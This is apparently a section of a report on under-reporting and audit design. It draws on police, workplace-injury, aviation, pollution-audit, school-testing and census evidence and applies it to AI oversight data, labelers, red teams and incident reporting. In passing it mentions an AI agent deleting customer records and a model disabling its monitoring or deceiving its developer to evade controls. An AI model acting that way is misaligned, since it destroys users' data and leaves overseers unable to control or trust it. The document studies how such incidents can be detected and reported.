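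Even with a uniform definition, a company could have improved its figure by testing on empty roads, or by encouraging drivers to wait longer before they took over, which would have made the tests more dangerous. An auditor could have checked the takeovers against each car's log, but the DMV received only the companies' totals and short descriptions.

### What injury logs leave out

The driving cases don't show how often employees keep an incident from their own managers. The best measurements of that come from workplace injuries. US employers must log the more serious injuries for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). A low injury rate helps a company win contracts and avoid inspections, so both workers and managers can have reasons to leave an injury out of the log.

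Tahira Probst, a psychologist at Washington State University, has studied both steps. For *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (2008), Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti compared the injuries in 38 construction contractors' OSHA logs with the medical claims made to the contractors' shared insurance program. They also surveyed 1,390 workers about their company's safety climate, meaning how seriously they thought it took safety. Companies with a poor climate had left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% for companies with a good climate.

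If two such companies each had 100 injuries that belonged in the log, the one with the good climate would record 53 and the other 19. A regulator who relied on the logs would think the company with the poor climate was almost three times safer.

The insurance claims served the same purpose as the emergency calls in HMIC's audit. Like the calls, they leave out anyone who told nobody, so the full shortfall was probably larger. The study also cannot prove that a poor climate caused the omissions, because managers who neglect safety may neglect paperwork too.

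Probst and Estrada studied the earlier step, from worker to employer, in *Accident Under-Reporting Among Employees* (2010). They asked 425 workers in five fairly dangerous industries how many accidents they had experienced and how many they had reported to their employer. For each accident workers reported, they left 2.48 unreported, so employers were not told about 71% of accidents, approximately. Under-reporting was worse where the safety climate was poor and where supervisors enforced safety rules inconsistently.

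This figure depends on memory and on what each person considered an accident, and many of the unreported accidents were presumably minor. It should not be multiplied by the contractors' figures, which covered only injuries serious enough for the log. But both studies, using different methods, found that the organizations with the worst safety climate had the least complete records.

Experts interviewed by the U.S. Government Accountability Office thought that bonuses for injury-free periods could discourage people from reporting injuries. If a whole crew loses a $200 bonus when one member reports a sprained wrist, that person has to disappoint everyone else. The office's review, *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), estimated that a quarter of American manufacturers had programs that rewarded low injury rates. It found only six studies of safety incentives, and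 neither of the two that examined effects on reporting found any.

Two studies are too few to rule out that bonuses suppress injury reports, and bonuses may do so only where workers already fear blame. But the evidence that they do is mostly opinion, whereas comparisons of records support the claim that safety climate affects reporting. Companies that want honest incident reports from engineers may gain more by changing how they treat people who report than by removing bonuses.

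The same office had earlier surveyed occupational health practitioners for a 2009 review of OSHA's audits. More than a third said that employers or workers had pressed them to provide too little treatment. The pressure exists because, under OSHA's rules, an injury that needs medical treatment goes into the log, but one that needs only first aid usually does not. Bandaging a cut instead of stitching it can therefore keep it out of the log, even if everyone describes the treatment truthfully.

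Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of what engineers at AI companies saw and what they reported. Software engineers may have less to fear than construction workers, and an AI agent usually leaves a log. But engineers may find an incident harder to recognize than a worker finds an injury, because they may mistake an agent's misbehavior for an ordinary bug.

### Who must report an AI incident

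Outside driving, laws on AI incidents are so new that they have produced few results so far. Among the main ones, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
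|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of high-risk systems |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
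| Who classifies the incident | The developer | The developer | The provider |
| Upstream record | Not required with the report | Not required with the report | Not required with the report, but authorities can ask for logs |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Originally August 2, 2026 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start of the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, until December 2027 for most uses. On that timetable, few providers would have to report serious incidents under Article 73 before then. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty, under Article 55, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

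All three laws let the company make the first classification, and California's definition leaves much to its judgment. A "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An engineer may be sure that a model disabled its monitoring but not know whether the risk of catastrophe rose materially. In the opening example, the engineer whose agent deleted customer records would have nothing to report under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one.

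A narrow definition has advantages, since a regulator that received every software fault might overlook the dangerous ones. But California's definition depends on an uncertain judgment, and uncertain cases are the easiest to misreport.

The regulators also start with less evidence than NHTSA had about Cruise. A California developer has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short plain description. It does not have to attach the model's logs, and there may be no injured pedestrian or local news story to check the description against. EU authorities can get more evidence, because providers of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs, generally for at least six months, and authorities can demand them. But authorities can only ask for the logs of incidents they have heard about, and logs kept for six months could be deleted before a report as late as Tesla's, which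 came 212 days after the fatal crash of November 2023.

California's Office of Emergency Services will have to publish anonymized summaries of incident reports starting in January 2027, the same month New York's reporting duty begins. If California's first summary contains no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether none occurred or whether developers decided that none qualified. California's law also exempts individual reports from public records requests, so a journalist could not match them to other evidence the way Lambert did with Tesla's.

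### Do protected channels help?

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, sends a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts may call the pilot for details, then remove everything that identifies the pilot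 and add the account to a public database. If the FAA finds out about the mistake some other way, it will usually waive the penalty as long as the pilot reported within ten days, did not break the rule on purpose and has had no recent violation. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

The waiver reduces what people lose by reporting honestly, so under the earlier rule they have less reason to misreport. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year, so people do use it, but we can't infer from that figure what they would have done without it.

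Denmark provides a better test. Until 2001 its air traffic controllers risked punishment if they reported their own mistakes, and they filed about 15 reports a year. Parliament then passed a law that made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. Controllers filed 980 reports in the following year. The number of incidents cannot have risen 65-fold in that time, so nearly all of the increase must have come from incidents that controllers would previously have kept to themselves. The figures are strong evidence that the law as a whole worked, but it also made failing to report an offense, so they don't show how much of the increase came from protecting reporters and how much from the threat of punishment for not reporting.

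Aviation reports also show why the number of reports doesn't measure how often mistakes happen. Suppose air traffic controllers make 1,000 mistakes in a year and report 10% of them, which gives 100 reports. After a new law they make 500 and report 40%, which gives 200. Reports have doubled even though controllers made half as many mistakes. Pilots in the American system also have more reason to report a mistake that radar has probably recorded, because they may need the penalty waiver, so the database overrepresents mistakes that were likely to be discovered anyway. Several people can report the same event, and nobody reports the flights on which nothing went wrong. NASA warns against using the numbers to estimate how common a problem is. The reports are useful for finding out that a problem exists and how it happens.

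SB 53 requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, whereas Washington's police employees said they had no reliable one. The law also forbids retaliation against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents and who report a serious danger. These rules protect people who warn about the company, but the aviation system mainly protects people who admit a mistake. SB 53 does not offer that protection to an engineer who gave an agent too much access and then watched it delete a database.

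A developer could build such a channel without a new law by promising not to discipline people who promptly report their own honest mistakes. The developer would still control what happens to the reports, as the FAA did before NASA took over. An outside body could instead collect reports from several developers and publish them without names, so that one developer could learn from another's near miss. Such a system would not have covered Cruise's handling of its crash, because someone had been hurt and the law already required a report.

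## Which audit designs could catch distortion in AI oversight data?

Protecting people who report honestly can bring in more reports, but somebody still has to check whether the reports are true. Researchers have tested ways to do this on pollution auditors in India and schoolteachers in Chicago, in both cases by comparing the original reports with a second measurement that the reporters did not control.

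### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many of its dirtier factories to file a yearly pollution audit. Each factory picks and pays its own auditor, so it can shop around for a lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors presumably skipped measurements.

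Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

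The colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne dust, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors put 7% of readings over the limit, while the repeat readings put 59% over it. The repeat readings also included more very low values. This suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number to save the cost of measuring, even at clean factories.

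Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported that a reading met the standard in about 29% of cases. Under the new system, this fell to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

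About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system were polluting 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those in the comparison group. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The average depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

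The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomize that step separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor can collect a higher fee without doing more work if nobody rechecks the readings, and an auditor who needs the factory's business next year has a reason to be lenient even with rechecks.

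The new system also had no noticeable effect on missing reports. In the first year, 70% of its factories filed an audit, compared with 74% of the others. In the second year, the shares were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The closest counterpart in AI is an outside red team that a developer hires and can decline to hire again. Several developers could instead pay into a common fund that assigns red teams to models at random, and a second team could repeat a sample of the tests. The Gujarat trial did not involve AI systems, so it is uncertain whether this design would work as well for them.

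### Teachers who changed test answers

Revisiting every reporter is expensive, so it helps to know which ones to check. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched for cheating by teachers in Chicago, where test scores could decide whether a school went on probation. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on a standardized test between 1993 and 2000.

They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, since pupils keep at least part of what they really learn. They combined this with four signs that someone had altered the answer sheets:

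- an unlikely block of identical answers to consecutive questions;
- unusually similar answers across the whole test;
- answers that were very similar on a few questions but not on the rest;
- pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Suspicious answers and temporary score jumps often occurred together in the most suspicious classes but rarely in ordinary ones. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5% of classes each year. The method could not detect a teacher who gave pupils extra time, and it missed many moderate cases when the researchers tested it by altering answer sheets themselves.

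These patterns alone might have had an innocent explanation, so in 2002 the school district let the researchers help choose classes to take a different version of the test a few weeks later. Specially trained staff gave the test and guarded the answer sheets. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports on 117 classes, 76 of them suspected of cheating. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year.

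| Classes | Change in reading score on the retest |
|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without unusually large gains | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tip | −6.8 |
| Chosen at random (reading and math combined) | −2.3 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | Slight increase |

The last two groups were essential to the test because they could show whether scores fell simply because pupils tried less hard on a retest that did not count. If so, scores should have fallen in every group. In the years just before, the district had retested the classes with the largest gains, which singles out excellent teachers as well as cheats. A labeling company that investigated only its fastest workers would make the same mistake.

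The district could afford to retest at most 120 classes, although the earlier research implied that about 200 cheated each year. It also avoided retesting many classes in any one school, because principals objected, and a few principals and parents refused the retest. Four classes were chosen because of anonymous tips, and the statistical signs would not have selected any of them. Four classes are too few to prove much, but their scores fell on the retest, which is a reason to keep a channel for tips even where the statistical screening is good.

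A labeling company could screen for similar signs, such as long runs of the same choice, or accurate ratings on hard items and inaccurate ones on easy items. It would still need a second rating of the same items to tell whether a suspicious pattern came from careless work.

### Interviews that never took place

Survey interviewers can save time by inventing an interview. To catch this, survey organizations recontact some households and check a few of the answers. In the 2010 US census, a separate staff did this for a sample of the households that census takers had contacted for not returning a form. The sample covered about 1.9 million of 32 million eligible cases, or 5.9%. In its *2010 Census Nonresponse Followup Quality Profile*, the Census Bureau judged the program successful at deterring and identifying falsification, but it was assessing its own work.

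If each case has a 5% chance of selection, a census taker who invents 20 interviews has a 64% chance of having at least one checked, while someone who invents three has only a 14% chance. Since the 1990s, survey organizations have therefore also aimed some re-interviews at suspicious cases. According to *Using Statistical Models for Sample Design of a Reinterview Program*, a 1989 proposal for choosing the sample that would catch the most falsifiers at a fixed cost required the organization to know in advance how interviewers falsify, which is hard to find out.

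It also matters who makes the second call. Savage's *Moving from Decentralized to Centralized Reinterview* explains that in 2014 the Commerce Department's inspector general told the bureau to set up a check that did not rely on supervisors, who might be biased when reporting falsification by their own staff. The people making the second call can cheat too. The *Data Falsification Task Force Report* (2022), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), lists re-interviews among the stages at which falsification can occur.

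A good design can also fail because it is not fully carried out. The Juneau Empire reported that in 2020 the Census Bureau did not complete 355,000 re-interviews, and that it re-interviewed nobody from the caseloads of more than a third of the census takers who had completed an interview. It also passed 70,000 flagged cases in which a clerk could not tell whether the original data were right. The Census Bureau (2020) replied that computer checks had screened every census taker's work for unusual patterns. But such checks can miss someone who invents plausible interviews at a normal pace, so they can't replace random re-interviews. The Office of Inspector General found that, on other surveys, the bureau had missed its re-interview goals and had not investigated discrepancies for falsification.

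### Gold questions

Labeling companies have a cheaper check in gold questions, the hidden tasks with known answers. Suppose a labeler is careless on a share s of the work, gets a share e of the careless answers wrong, and makes no mistakes otherwise. The chance of getting through n gold questions without a mistake is

(1 − se)ⁿ

A labeler who is careless half the time and gets 30% of those answers wrong has a 15% chance of getting each gold question wrong. With 20 gold questions, about 4% of such labelers will answer them all correctly and go undetected. This assumes they can't recognize the gold questions. If they can, they will answer those carefully and rush the rest.

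| Gold questions recognized, out of 20 | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 16 | 52% |
| 20 | 100% |

Labelers can learn to recognize gold questions if a company reuses a small set and they compare notes. Checco, Bates and Demartini described an attack on gold questions in 2018. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites that attack as a reason to use at least a few tens of gold questions, and up to about a hundred.

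A pass mark that allows no mistakes also fails honest people. If careful labelers get 3% of gold questions wrong, 46% of them will make at least one mistake in 20 questions. A company that allows one mistake will fail only 12% of careful labelers, but 18% of the careless ones will pass.

Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that gold questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. They use a reward model to pick the comparisons it is most confident about, and suggest that experts then check the selection. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

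They tested this on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Some saw gold questions chosen in this way, and others saw obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". In both groups, they compared people who passed every check with people who failed at least one. The difference in accuracy on ordinary questions was larger with the gold questions, so the gold questions were better at identifying good labelers. The comparison does not show that gold questions made anyone more careful.

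Choosing gold questions by a reward model's confidence can let careless labelers pass. If the reward model has learned to favor long answers, it may be most confident where the longer answer is also the better one. A labeler who always picks the longer answer would then pass every gold question, however many the company used. The company should include comparisons in which the shorter answer is clearly right. If it includes five, a labeler who judges by length alone 40% of the time has only an 8% chance of passing all five.

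### Checks that need no right answer

Hidden test questions need a known answer, and many preferences have none. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that comparing a labeler with an expert works poorly for the same reason, and they propose checking whether labelers are consistent with themselves.

Suppose a labeler rates some pairs twice, has stable preferences, and reads carefully a share q of the time, choosing at random otherwise. The two ratings will match whenever both were careful, and half the time in all other cases:

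q² + (1 − q²)/2 = (1 + q²)/2

An audit can have labelers rate the same pairs twice and check how often their ratings match. Liu, Wang and colleagues support this method with mathematical analysis and real preference data. In their model, a careless labeler flips a coin, so a labeler who is careful 90% of the time will match their earlier ratings on about 90% of pairs, and one who is careful half the time on about 63%. But someone who always picks the longer answer will match on 100%, and the model leaves out such shared shortcuts, the ones that do the most harm to a reward model.

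Agreement between different labelers has the same blind spot, because people who share a shortcut also agree with one another. A method called peer prediction tries to get more out of agreement, by rewarding a labeler whose answers help to predict other people's. It has trouble when several labelers secretly use the same chatbot. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a correction. The company asks a chatbot to rate the items too, then looks separately at the items to which the chatbot gave the same answer. Within such a group, a labeler's score is roughly

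(agreement with a colleague on the same item) − (agreement across two different items)

When the company's chatbot has chosen answer A, two labelers who copy it will also choose A nearly every time. They agree about as often on two different pairs as on the same pair, so subtracting the first rate from the second gives a score close to zero. Two careful people might each choose A on 70% of these pairs and agree with each other on 80%. Across different pairs they would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so their score is 0.22, which puts them ahead of the copiers, who would have ranked first on plain agreement.

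Zhang and colleagues proved that the method works under certain assumptions, including one about how people cheat. The proof covers labelers who copy a chatbot or guess on some items and answer honestly on the rest, but it does not reliably cover those who form their own opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's. They tested the method on real ratings with simulated cheaters, because nobody knew which of the real labelers had cheated. In a set of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, they replaced some labelers' answers with GPT-4's choices, random choices or a repeated favorite.

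Each method's score was how often it ranked an honest labeler above a cheater, so guessing would score 50%. Plain agreement averaged 65% and the new method 85%. In the hardest tenth of the simulated groups, plain agreement scored 40% or less, so it ranked cheaters above honest labelers more often than not. Older statistical methods often did better when there were no chatbot users.

The method worked most reliably when the company queried the same model that the cheaters used, but in practice the company would have to guess which model that was. The experiments used GPT-4 and older or smaller models. If current models rate answers more as people do, cheaters who copy them may be harder to detect.

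The new method doesn't correct for shortcuts that people share with one another but not with the chatbot. Two labelers who both pick the longer answer will agree more often when they judge the same pair than when they judge different pairs, so the formula rewards them as if they had read carefully.

### What labelers and reviewers earn

Gold questions and the other checks work better when their results have consequences, but labelers who know about a check can adjust to it. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyzed a bonus for passing a test and found that as the number of gold questions grows, a labeler can reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass. Extra gold questions therefore help less than ordinary statistics would suggest. The gap between what the company gets and what it would get if it could observe effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number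 of gold questions, so going from 20 to 80 reduces the gap by a factor of about 2.4.

Liu, Wang and colleagues proved that pay rising steadily with measured quality does better as the number of checks, n, grows, because the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The same increase from 20 checks to 80 cuts the gap by a factor of four. One reason may be that a labeler who is already sure of passing gains nothing more from a pass-or-fail bonus. Both are mathematical results about labelers who weigh effort against money, and neither involved paying real people.

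In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) paid real annotators for accuracy. A model drafted a detailed description of each short video, and an annotator wrote a critique that the model used to correct it. A reviewer then checked the result. Annotators earned a bonus if the reviewer found no errors, and reviewers earned one for each valid correction. Annotators could see the reviewers' corrections and appeal to the researchers.

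The second check seems to have improved the critiques. When Cen and colleagues trained a model on critiques from before the check, it identified the better of two descriptions 73.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training on the checked critiques raised this to 89.8%. The test descriptions came from the same project, which may have made the gain look larger. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the bonus, because it didn't compare annotators with and without one. The annotators were unusual in that they were the top 3% of more than 600 applicants and had a month of paid training.

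Paying reviewers for the errors they find gives them the opposite incentive to a police sergeant who wants fewer burglaries. This helps against downgrading, but it also pushes reviewers to report errors that aren't there. That pressure is tolerable for video, where someone can rewatch the clip and check whether the camera moved. For preferences, a reviewer could "correct" an honest choice and collect the bonus. Two friends could also profit if one planted mistakes for the other to find, unless the company assigned reviewers at random, as Duflo and colleagues did with auditors.

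### An upstream check for each AI reporter

None of these labeler checks starts from unreported events. The police audits that found unrecorded crimes started from victims' calls, and the study of construction injuries started from insurance claims. AI developers could start from similar records for each kind of reporter.

For labelers, the original prompts and answers are the upstream record. An auditor can draw a random sample of rated pairs and give them to other labelers from the same pool, who are paid hourly, work without a timer, and don't see the first rating. The auditor should then count the changed ratings and check their direction. Suppose 300 of 1,000 ratings change. If the timer had made no difference, about 150 would switch to the longer answer and 150 to the shorter one. If 200 switch to the shorter answer and 100 to the longer one, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference,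 and the original labelers were probably using length as a shortcut. The audit will miss any bias that people keep when they have plenty of time, such as a preference for answers that flatter them.

Red-teamers' testing software should automatically save every conversation, including failed attempts, with the time and the tester's role. The auditor samples from all conversations instead of the reported findings, and independently judges which attacks worked and how serious they were. In the earlier example, a team made 100 attempts and five succeeded, but its manager persuaded it to report only two. An auditor who read a random 30 of the 98 unreported conversations would have a 33% chance of missing all three hidden successes. With so few conversations, the auditor should read them all. In a larger test, software could flag likely successes to read first, as long as someone also read a random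 sample of the rest. The log won't include attacks that a manager stopped the team from trying, though it will show when testing ended.

To check incident reporting, an auditor can start with the traces that failures tend to leave, such as restored backups, revoked permissions, emergency shutdowns and customer complaints. Most will have nothing to do with AI misbehavior. Say a company restored 200 backups in three months. An auditor investigates a random 50 and finds that ten were needed because of something an AI agent did, but engineers reported only four of those ten incidents. The best estimate for all 200 is that about 24 of 40 such incidents went unreported. Because the sample contains only ten incidents, the true unreported share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 85%, but even 30% would be worth knowing.

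Auditors can also use two separate sources to estimate roughly how many incidents both missed. If 40 incidents appear in the logs, 30 in complaints, and 20 in both, then complaints cover half of the logged incidents. If they also cover half of all incidents, the total is 60, and ten appear in neither source. This estimate is too low if the incidents that customers complain about are also more likely to be logged. The logs must be stored where neither the engineers nor any AI agent can alter or delete them.

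The table compares the designs on careless work, shared bias, downgrading and missing reports.

| Design | Evidence so far | Careless work | Shared bias | Downgrading | Missing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, independent pay and rechecks | Randomized trial with real auditors | Yes | Yes, if recheckers do not share it | Yes | No |
| Statistical screening and retest | Real classes, with comparison groups | If it leaves a pattern | If the retest removes its cause | If it leaves a pattern | No |
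| Re-interviews | Routine use in surveys | Invented or wrong answers | Mostly no | If the second interview covers the same facts | No |
| Gold questions | Proofs, and a test on 90 online workers | Yes, if labelers can't recognize them | Only if the questions target it | Only on cases with a known answer | No |
| Self-consistency | Proofs and real preference data | Yes, if careless choices are random | No | No | No |
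| Peer prediction with a chatbot's ratings | Proofs, and real ratings with simulated cheaters | Yes | Only copying from a chatbot | No | No |
| Paid reviewers | Real annotators, but no separate test of the bonus | Yes | If reviewers do not share it | Yes | Only omissions within an item |
| Matching reports to upstream records | Police and injury audits; untested here for AI | Yes | If the auditor does not share it | Yes | Yes, if the event left a trace |

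None of the labeler studies in the table is an independent audit of a developer or a labeling vendor. Liu, Cai and colleagues recruited their own participants, Zhang and colleagues added artificial cheaters to existing data, and Cen and colleagues checked work they had commissioned. Their results are evidence of how well the methods work, but not of how much of any company's oversight data is distorted.

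### Cost, privacy and the next target

Re-rating is fairly cheap. At six minutes a pair, 1,000 pairs take 100 hours, which costs $1,500 at the $15 an hour that was typical in the union's survey of data workers. Re-rating answers to questions that need a doctor or a chemist would cost far more. Gold questions add little to the cost if they make up 5 or 10% of the work, but the company has to keep writing new ones. Investigating incidents is probably the most expensive check, because someone has to reconstruct what happened, and the engineers who understand the system are busy.

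Privacy and security limit what an outside auditor can examine. An agent's logs may contain customers' messages or medical details, and successful red-team attacks may contain instructions for causing serious harm. A developer could remove names from the data, let auditors examine it on the developer's own machines, and allow them to take away only counts. Labelers and engineers have a claim to privacy too. Recording every mouse movement might help a company detect careless work, but it would also put more pressure on people who already feel rushed. An audit that names each engineer who failed to file a report could undermine a reporting channel that promises not to punish honest mistakes. Publishing a whole department's rate of missed reports would give a regulator most of what it needs.

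People can also manipulate any score that affects their pay. In Gujarat, auditors' accuracy pay was based on the differences between their readings and the repeat readings, averaged across pollutants, so an auditor could in principle report one pollutant too low and another too high and still get a perfect average. Labelers may learn what kind of question tends to be gold. A developer that promises to match 95% of its logs to incident reports could reach that figure by logging less.

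A company can guard against this by letting gold questions or reviews affect pay, while also having a smaller random sample re-rated with no time limit and no effect on anyone's pay. If labelers' gold scores rise from 90% to 98% but their agreement with the untimed ratings stays at 70%, they have probably got better at the gold questions but not at the work. Similarly, research that Jacob and Levitt cite found that much of the improvement on high-stakes tests in schools did not carry over to other tests of the same skills.
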